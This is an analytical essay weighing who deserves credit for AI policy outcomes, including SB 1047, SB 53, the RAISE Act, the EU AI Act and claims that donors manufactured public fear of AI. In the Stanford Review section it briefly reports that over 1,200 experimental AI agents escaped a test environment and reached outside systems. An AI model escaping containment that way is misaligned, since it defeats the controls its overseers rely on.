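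The idea for the bill may have come from elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten quotes a New York Times report that Wiener thought of it after attending "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. Some of them probably belonged to the safety community. If so, the community could have influenced Wiener without any sponsor or donor planning it.

AI companies also changed the text. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. Three weeks later, Wiener said he had accepted a number of the company's proposals, but not all, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

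Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, published a list of the changes. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, credits conversations with companies, academics and open-source developers in general. Several of the amendments made the bill weaker:

- The state would no longer set up a Frontier Model Division to oversee the rules.
- Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
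- Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent harm, instead of giving "reasonable assurance".
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on adapting an existing model would have no duties under the bill.

Other amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would have had to publish their safety protocols, and auditors would have had to follow binding regulations. The headline crediting Anthropic is therefore accurate for some of the changes, but identifying which ones requires comparing the company's letter with the amendments clause by clause.

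The concessions did not satisfy most of the industry. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it, the public broadcaster KQED reported.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether anyone would use a model in a high-risk setting, and he wanted regulation with a firmer basis in evidence.

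A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of where people use them, and puts most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom's first two objections therefore apply about as well to SB 53 as to SB 1047, so they are unlikely to explain the veto by themselves. His third objection may be genuine, because by 2025 he had a report from experts he had chosen. SB 53 was also much cheaper for companies, which fits the view that lobbying decided the veto.

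After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its sponsors said in a joint statement that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Newsom's veto message partly supports this claim, since he conceded that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about AI's dangers.

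The documents show that safety groups helped produce SB 1047 but did not control the process. Wiener rewrote the bill to meet companies' objections, and Governor Newsom still vetoed it. Nobody outside Newsom's office knows whether he would have signed it if the companies had not objected.

### SB 53, the law Newsom signed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to report on how California should regulate the most advanced models. The Office of the Governor of California says in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law builds on that report. In the same announcement, Wiener thanks the governor for convening the group and working with him to refine the bill.

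KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark said he was proud to have helped Wiener "bring industry to the table", and that Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said she was proud to have worked with both Wiener and Newsom. The headline suggests that the industry's preferences did much to shape the bill. Two weeks later, David Sacks called Anthropic "principally responsible" for the rush of state AI bills.

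The dates limit what the governor can claim. According to Tech Policy Press, Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025 and the experts published their final report in June. That report therefore can't have prompted the bill. But Wiener said in February that he was closely following the group's work, and he added the main transparency requirements in July, after the report came out.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from that September by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lets readers trace individual clauses. It compares the bill with SB 1047 and the report, and lists the cuts legislators made "to address opposition concerns".

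| Part of the bill | Support in earlier texts | Final form |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing cluster for researchers | SB 1047 | Kept |
| Protection for whistleblowers | SB 1047 and the report | Kept, but not for contractors |
| Published safety plans | SB 1047 as amended, and the report | Kept, with simpler disclosures |
| Incident reports from companies and the public | The report | Kept, but some incidents count only if they cause harm |
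| Independent audits from 2030 | SB 1047, and the report's emphasis on outside evaluation | Removed |
| Revenue threshold for the strictest duties | None; the report warned against thresholds of this kind | Raised from $100 million to $500 million |
| Largest civil penalty | SB 1047 set much higher ones | Cut from $10 million to $1 million |

The governor's account fits the incident reporting rules well, because the experts had recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from others. It fits the audits and the revenue threshold poorly, because on both, legislators moved away from the experts' recommendations and towards what the bill's opponents wanted, or at least towards a law that would affect fewer companies.

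The opponents did not get everything they asked for. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thanked legislators for the amendments but still opposed the bill without further changes. They quoted the report's warning about revenue thresholds and argued that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build risky models. The quotation is accurate, though it clearly served the groups' interest in lighter rules. A business group's claim that SB 53 passed over its objections would be true, as would a safety group's claim that business weakened the bill.

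SB 53 has much smaller penalties than the 2024 bill, SB 1047. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused harm could have paid up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million, and up to 30% for repeat offences. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

Anthropic's letter of support is some evidence for Sacks's charge. The company wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. The law would therefore cost Anthropic little and would stop rivals from abandoning those practices to save money. That would benefit Anthropic commercially, though it is also a safety argument for the law. But most of the duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the law would do little to crush start-ups. Calling Anthropic "principally responsible" is also wrong, at least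 for California, because the company did not sponsor SB 53, and the law's main parts come from a bill that it had asked Wiener to soften.

Encode has a stronger claim because it sponsored both bills, along with Economic Security California Action. Secure AI Project joined them in sponsoring SB 53. The sponsors had different interests. The Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader in AI* (2025) mentions the public computing cluster before the safety rules, while most AI safety groups would have put the safety rules first.

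The committee's list of supporters has 56 entries, including labour unions, children's advocates and the University of California. Encode appears three times under slightly different names, so the list is only a rough guide to the size of the coalition. The state Senate had passed the bill by 37 votes to 0, so no single supporter is likely to have been decisive there. The bill also needed the signature of Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047.

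Wiener might still have introduced a bill without the sponsors, and Newsom had promised in his veto message to work with the legislature on one. It is less clear whether that bill would have contained the same protections, because the records show who asked for a law and which clauses opponents got cut, but not what Wiener would have written alone.

The removal of audits from SB 53 may have been a postponement rather than a permanent victory for the industry. Newsom has since signed a bill that sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

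### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI tried to find out who was behind some of its critics. On August 19, 2025, a process server came with a subpoena to the home of Tyler Johnston, founder and only employee of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies (Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode and Nathan Calvin, who had joined Encode from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

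OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its court fight with Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a competitor. The Decoder reported that OpenAI seemed to suspect large competitors of backing or coordinating the nonprofits. In its subpoena to Encode, OpenAI asked for documents about any part Musk had in founding the group, and for the group's communications with Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to a report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*.

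The suspicion had some basis. Encode had filed a brief that supported some of Musk's arguments against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, cited the brief and said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. But a group that wanted OpenAI to stay under nonprofit control had reason to file such a brief whether or not Musk paid for it, so the brief is only weak evidence that he did.

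Calvin said the documents about Musk and Zuckerberg did not exist. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". These denials deserve a little more weight than ordinary press statements, because a group that hides documents from a court risks punishment. Kwon did not identify any payment from Musk to either group in his public defence.

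OpenAI's demand also went well beyond Musk. Johnston said it amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. If his description is correct, the company could have learned a great deal about its critics' contacts even if Musk had no connection with them. Calvin and Johnston called this intimidation. Kwon replied that such subpoenas are routine, that sheriff's deputies commonly deliver them, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to make it consistent with other standards.

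The Assembly committee's lists are consistent with Kwon's account, since they name OpenAI as neither a supporter nor an opponent. But companies often let trade associations oppose bills publicly on their behalf, so the lists don't show what OpenAI's lobbyists said in private. The subpoenas are well documented. The theory that a competitor directed the nonprofits remains unsupported, and OpenAI's motive for making such broad requests is still disputed.

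### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Assembly member Alex Bores and state Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the New York bill. Both bills required safety plans and incident reports, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found New York's stricter in several ways. New York's bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations.

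Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes with its sponsors. She kept the 72-hour deadline but reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. In her announcement, she said the law built on California's framework.

Bores and Gounardes can therefore claim credit for the original bill and the faster deadline. Companies that wanted lower penalties got them, but that doesn't prove their lobbying was the cause. Hochul may simply have wanted New York's law to resemble California's. Supporters of SB 53 can also claim some indirect influence in New York, though their claim is weaker for the bill the legislature passed in June, because SB 53 had not yet taken its final form.

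The California and New York laws partly duplicate each other, since a company that publishes a safety plan to comply with California's has already done much of what New York's requires. A group that helped pass both laws exaggerates its achievement if it counts each company's plan twice. New York's law adds more where it is stricter, as with the deadline, and would also add more if a court struck down California's law but not New York's.

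Leading the Future's campaign against Bores in the 2026 primary shows that the super PAC held him responsible for the act, but not that the act depended on him. The published versions of the bill confirm who wrote it and how it changed. They don't show who persuaded Hochul to change it, because she negotiated in private.

### The 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws

On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. The moratorium was originally meant to last ten years. Senators had already cut it to five and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal funding for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to CalMatters (2025).

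Many people claimed the victory or received credit for it:

- **Consumer groups.** Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget in Major Blow* credits a broad coalition that included 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and faith leaders.
- **Child-safety groups.** Common Sense Media (2025) presented the vote as the right decision for children and families.
- **State officials.** Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, wrote "This is how you take on big tech!" A working group of state lawmakers said the fight had united them, as Andrews reported for a privacy professionals' association.
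- **Conservative populists.** TechYes' *Senate drops ai moratorium budget bill* attributes a crucial senator's change of mind mainly to a backlash led by Steve Bannon and the activist Mike Davis.

AI safety groups had campaigned against the moratorium too, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed it. The Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed it.

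The vote itself is an extreme case of redundancy, because no single senator's vote was necessary. If 48 of the 99 senators who supported the amendment had switched sides, it would still have passed by 51 votes to 49. But the margin is a poor measure of how close the fight had been, because senators often abandon a proposal once they know it will lose. Even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it (PBS). Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media said the moratorium had looked likely to survive hours earlier.

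Senator Marsha Blackburn's change of mind is the event that needs explaining. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had been one of the first opponents of the moratorium, then agreed to a compromise with Cruz over the weekend. By the end of Monday she was a lead sponsor of the amendment to remove it, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), a timeline by EPIC, a privacy group that had opposed the provision.

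The timing favours the populists' claim. The attorneys general and many other groups had already objected when Blackburn accepted the compromise, so their objections alone had not stopped her. The backlash came afterwards, and she withdrew within about a day. But other groups also attacked the compromise that day, and any of them could have contributed to her withdrawal.

The compromise would have let states keep enforcing laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses. Neither subject has much to do with AI catastrophe, which is some evidence that safety groups were not the main influence on her.

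Blackburn may not have been necessary either. The amendment needed 51 votes, and the Democrats and their allies had 47 seats, so it required four Republicans. Susan Collins of Maine also sponsored it. If three more Republicans would have joined her without Blackburn, the moratorium would have failed anyway. No vote took place while the compromise stood, so we don't know whether they would have.

People who helped defeat the moratorium may also have helped SB 53, the California AI safety law that Newsom signed three months later. A moratorium could have made the law unenforceable or forced California to give up federal money to keep it. By that reasoning, Bannon and Davis can claim some counterfactual influence over SB 53, although its supporters did not mention them when celebrating it. The claim assumes that Congress would otherwise have enacted the moratorium and that California would have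 chosen the money over the law.

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were again seeking support for similar language by November 2025. That attempt also failed. Trump's executive order of December 11 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

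Congress had passed no law to override the states' AI rules by November 29, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House published a framework for legislation in March, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's AI Act. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI, so federal pressure may have had an effect without a new federal law.

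The leading House proposal began as a draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The resulting FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mainly with risk transparency and incident reports. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus in Congress. On November 19, Trahan called for a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January.

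The July 2025 coalition can therefore claim to have helped keep the states free to legislate for almost 17 months, up to late November 2026. Only members that were necessary to that result can claim all of it, and the dispute over Blackburn's change of mind suggests that most were not.

### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which people can use for many different tasks. Supporters of the Future of Life Institute say it helped get these rules into the act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against business lobbying, argues that technology companies weakened the rules. The act's successive drafts show that both claims can be true.

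The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, regulated AI systems according to their intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose systems. That August, the Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to cover them. In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency of the Council produced the first draft that addressed them directly. Under this draft, however, putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring it under the act.

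In 2022 the member states changed direction, and the Council's position that December would have applied some of the requirements for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed duties for the developers of all "foundation models", its term for large models trained on broad data. That November the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for these models. Negotiators reached a compromise in December, and the act became law in 2024.

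| Clause | Earlier text | Final act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether general-purpose models have their own rules | None in the 2021 proposal | They do | Stronger |
| Duty to assess and reduce risks | All foundation models, in Parliament's text | Only models with "systemic risk" | Weaker |
| Open-source models | Same duties as others, in Parliament's text | Exempt from some duties unless they pose systemic risk | Weaker |
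| Testing and security for the most powerful models | Codes of conduct, in the three governments' proposal | Binding duties | Stronger |

Who appears to have won depends on which draft the final rules are compared with. They are a clear gain over the Commission's proposal for people who wanted to regulate general-purpose models, but a partial victory for companies when compared with Parliament's version. Campaigners on either side can choose the draft that makes the other side look stronger or their own look more successful.

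Released documents show that companies asked for weaker rules. In 2023 Time published a paper, obtained through a freedom of information request, that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. The final act doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk merely because someone could use them for a high-risk purpose, which is close to what the company wanted. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar limits, so OpenAI's paper may have made no difference by itself.

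The same difficulty applies to the Future of Life Institute. It was early in asking the EU to regulate general-purpose AI, which the EU later did, but academics, other campaign groups and members of Parliament also asked early. ChatGPT convinced many politicians that general-purpose AI mattered, and it probably helps to explain why Parliament went further in 2023. It can't explain the first change, because OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, months after France, as Council president, had drafted requirements for general-purpose systems. The institute's claim is therefore stronger for the decision to include these systems than for the details that followed.

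The threshold for systemic risk is one of those details. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Regulators can also consider other measures, such as the number of users. The drafts show when the threshold appeared, but not who first suggested it or what each government conceded in return during the closed negotiations of late 2023.

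Groups that influenced the EU's AI Act may also have indirectly influenced California's SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that SB 53 draws inspiration from the EU act, as well as from SB 1047 and the governor's report. The Future of Life Institute openly supported SB 53, and any influence it had on the European rules would also have given it an indirect role in California's. OpenAI would have had an indirect role too if its lobbying helped shape the European rules.

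## The claim that donors manufactured public fear of AI

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, which gives legislators a reason to regulate it. In November 2025, David Sacks argued that effective altruist donors had manufactured this worry, which would be a reason to discount the polls. His claim is easier to test than one about a private meeting, because pollsters had been asking about AI for years.

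### Sacks's argument

Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks blamed American distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks took the figure from a funding map by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. The map covers hundreds of groups and traces much of their funding to four donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum's creator Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Sacks also compared two polls, in which 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States saw more benefit than harm in AI, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

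The strongest form of this argument is that donors can spread fear without buying advertisements. Grants pay for institutes, whose staff organise open letters and give interviews, and people hear the warning so often that it comes to seem obvious. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call such a process an "availability cascade", in which an idea seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Weiss-Blatt adds in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* that safety groups test messages about extinction on people of different parties, ages and education levels. Groups that do this plainly want to persuade the public, but most campaigns test their messages and many still fail.

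Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and that leaders of both parties share its concern, but it did not address whether its grants changed public opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a well-known blog on effective altruism, answered Sacks more directly. He told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, not the catastrophes that worry the billionaires. He also called the network fragmented, while Weiss-Blatt calls it "top down". Both could be right, since hundreds of groups can depend on a few donors without coordinating what they say.

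### What the $1 billion includes

Weiss-Blatt's first total, in Techdirt's *2023*, was half a billion dollars in grants since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy but also from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and FTX's Future Fund. She counted money for reducing existential and similar risks from advanced AI, and excluded money for work on privacy, fairness, disinformation and jobs.

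*Test Information Space*, an online collection of bookmarks, preserves a post in which Weiss-Blatt says that two summaries of the public data, one totalling $500 million and the other $883 million, had left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. She put the totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion with that money included.

According to EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, the $665 million was a single gift of cryptocurrency from Buterin in 2021. It makes up 57% of the lower total. But the figure is what the institute received, and any money it had not yet spent could not have contributed to public fear of AI. In the earlier article, Weiss-Blatt also wrote that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds. If those funds included Buterin's gift, Musk would have had to give about $6 billion, so the percentage probably describes an earlier period.

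The remaining half billion wasn't all for persuasion. Weiss-Blatt selected grants by subject, so a university's technical research counts the same as a publicity campaign. For example, her description fits Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which helped build an AI company. Longterm Wiki estimates that 68% of the about $50 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarking, which test what models can do. The wiki must be using a narrow definition, since the funder reports committing $168 million to AI that year, but the 68% figure still suggests that research took a large share.

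Her criterion also covers groups outside the United States, so the total that Sacks used to explain American opinion includes a grant to a British institute. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, so some groups may never have received the grants its fund announced, or may have had to return them.

Pirate Wires gives a similar-looking figure of $1.25 billion, but that is what six grantmakers with ties to effective altruism spent in 2025 alone. The total probably includes causes other than AI, because Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders, committed only $351 million to AI that year. Readers could easily mistake one figure for confirmation of the other.

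If groups had spent the whole $1.1 billion evenly over eleven years and used a tenth of it to address the American public, they would have spent $10 million a year on this, or about 4 cents per adult. The one-tenth share is hypothetical, and spending is an imperfect measure of reach. In 2023, for example, newspapers around the world reported the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, which cost little to write.

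An Open Philanthropy employee who posts as lukeprog wrote that most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks had come from dozens of people working mostly behind the scenes, and that public argument was a small part of the work. This fits a network that spent little on swaying the public. But it does not rebut the capture claims, because his examples of progress include chip export controls and the European code of practice for general-purpose models.

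### Whether concern followed the money

If the grants produced distrust, it should have grown as donors spent. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) tracks the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025.

Donors had been paying for this work since 2014, so if it had steadily raised public concern, the rise should have appeared before 2023. Concern also stayed flat from 2023 to 2025, while Coefficient Giving's annual AI commitments grew quickly. The timing of the jump in concern fits ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety each published an open letter on AI risk in 2023, so donor-funded groups may have contributed.

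Weiss-Blatt's own history of that year allows for other causes of public fear. In Techdirt, she dates the turning point to a New York Times column, published before either letter, about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. After that, she writes, news outlets competed to publish the most alarming headline. Many people who signed the first letter did not believe that AI threatened human existence, but wanted to draw attention to other risks.

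Americans became slightly more optimistic about AI during the years when the supposed propaganda was reaching them, which counts against Sacks's argument. Fortune (2026) reported that he was still citing the national differences in optimism in January and that they came from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The institute's *2025 AI Index Report*, which draws on surveys by Ipsos, shows that the American figure of 39% was 4 points higher than in 2022.

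A nationwide campaign should also have raised concern among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The messages may have worked only on liberals, but it seems at least as likely that the Trump administration's promotion of AI made liberals trust it less, and conservatives trust it more, than they otherwise would have.

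### Other countries

China differs from the United States in much more than donor spending. Its government controls the news media, and many of its people have seen technology and incomes advance together within their lifetimes. The other countries in the Stanford report are more informative. Indonesia (80%) and Thailand (77%) were nearly as optimistic as China, while Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%) were about as doubtful as the United States.

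Most of the groups that critics name are American or British, so donors' money is unlikely to explain Dutch opinion. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) provides similar evidence. Half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in the United States, compared with 16% of South Koreans. South Korea has a free press, so Chinese censorship is also a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

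These comparisons show that a country can be as wary of AI as the United States without a large donor-funded network of its own. They can't rule out a donor effect, because warnings from California also reach Amsterdam through the news.

### What people say they fear

Adelstein underestimated how many people accept the donors' main message. In an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would end humanity, and 63% thought humans were likely to lose control of AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Safety groups have worked for years to spread these ideas, so the survey is some of the best evidence for Sacks's claim. But films about killer machines spread the same ideas long before the donors did.

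People can agree with a pollster that something is a risk without being preoccupied with it. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. When pollsters ask about several risks, people tend to worry more about risks other than human extinction. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances, concerned about jobs, and in favor of slowing AI development without stopping it.

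Many people had reasons to object to AI that were unrelated to talk of extinction. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over the fear that AI would replace them, and California nurses protested against "untested" AI in hospitals a year later (Fortune, March 2026). In Pew's 2023 survey, 53% said AI did more to hurt than help people keep their personal information private. Child-safety groups with their own long-standing agenda were also among the main opponents of the federal moratorium on state AI laws.

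People also object to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI models. Lichtenberg cites tracking by Gallup and two other organisations showing that a majority came to oppose them in February and March 2026. A later Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 77% worried about higher electricity prices, a concern people can have without any warning from AI safety groups. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year.

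Sacks later offered a rival explanation. In June 2026, after leaving his White House post, he blamed AI companies' chief executives for hyping the technology's enormous risks without explaining its benefits, Fortune (2026) reported. If their speeches turned the public against AI, less of the public's fear can be attributed to the donors' $1 billion.

### The Stanford Review's account of a coordinated campaign

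In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to build public support for a government-mandated slowdown. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang 2026) argued that effective altruists had exploited three events. On July 21 OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental agents had escaped a test environment and gained access to outside systems. A week later about 1,300 employees of leading laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling on the government to slow the automation of AI development. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

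Wang's evidence of coordination is strongest for the letter. Two nonprofits with links to effective altruism, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise it. Guidelight's Page Hedley spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker. But any letter with 1,300 signatures needs organisers, and their role doesn't explain why so many people signed, including Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

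Some of the other links are weak evidence. Wang notes that Longview received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund, but FTX collapsed in 2022, before Hedley worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025. He also points out that Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced AI bills two days after the July disclosure, had accepted donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so lists of company donations combine gifts from employees and political committees. Obernolte's bill, the FRONTIER Act, would limit state safety rules, which would be an odd goal for a campaign to restrain AI developers.

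The same method could link the article to Sacks, who joined the Stanford Review as a student, according to a profile reposted in *Strategic Initiatives*. His membership decades ago is not evidence that he had anything to do with the article.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a similar case about Coxon alone. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, before he worked at any AI laboratory. Goertzel says he could not confirm the exact sum. If he is right about the scholarship, Coxon was probably worried about AI before he joined the industry, which is important context for readers who took him for an ordinary engineer alarmed by his work.

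That evidence is far from showing that the resignation was staged. Goertzel infers planning from the timing and from career advice that encouraged effective altruists to take jobs at AI companies, but he thinks Coxon's fears are heartfelt. Coxon wrote that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt", but someone staging a resignation would also deny it. He left two months before his shares in the company vested, and that financial loss is better evidence of his sincerity than his denial.

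The public response is hard to explain by organisation alone. Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. The donors were active on all three occasions. They had more money by September than in February, but their funding had not grown a hundredfold, as the number of views had. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had already made people receptive, and that chance may explain the rest, since a post that happens to gain early attention attracts more.

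### The polls after September 2026

After Trump and his officials began attacking fears of AI as a hoax, Forlini wrote that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown, and cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The poll's timing makes it weak evidence of how the attacks affected public opinion. On September 16, two days after Trump's posts, the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll with nearly the same result. If it was the same poll, many of the respondents had probably answered before Trump posted.

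The 53% of October 2025, the 63% of mid-September and Quinnipiac's 73% at the end of that month come from surveys that asked different questions, so they don't establish a steady climb. The first survey asked whether destruction was likely, the second whether there was at least a moderate risk, and the third whether people were concerned. One person could answer no to the first and yes to the other two without changing their mind. Measuring a change requires asking similar samples the same question before and after.

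YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from September 18 to 21, describes a rapid rise in concern. It found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Even a real increase would be hard to attribute to anyone, because within about two months Americans had heard about the escaped agents, the employees' letter, Coxon's resignation, the company chiefs' calls for slower development and the president's dismissal of all of it. The administration's attacks could have calmed Republicans while alarming Democrats, and neither effect would show in the national average.

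### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Campaigners against AI's present harms complain that the same messages make people fear the wrong dangers. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) suggests this could happen because imagined catastrophes come with large hypothetical numbers, while immediate effects are harder to quantify.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern about different risks.

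The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about present harms. Respondents also worried much more about present harms than about existential ones. These results count against the claim that fear of catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms, at least in public opinion. They also give Sacks some support, because messages about extinction can increase fear of extinction. But respondents read only a few headlines and answered the questionnaire immediately afterward, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts or how much of the public's existing fear came from such messages.

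The experiments also don't show what happened in Congress. A respondent can rate every risk as serious, but a committee that spends a morning on rogue AI has less time for biased hiring software. Unlike the participants, legislators also hear from lobbyists, advisers and donors. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a repost of a Politico report, an AI and biosecurity researcher in Washington said that constant repetition was pushing lawmakers towards focusing on existential risk. The researcher asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding, which suggests that speaking carried some risk, but the claim is still one person's impression.

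Records of hearings would be better evidence, although even they could be misleading. Suppose six of the ten hearings Congress held on AI in one year were about present harms, and a few years later twelve of forty were. The share would have fallen from 60% to 30% even though the number of hearings on present harms had doubled.

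## Using contested claims in an evaluation

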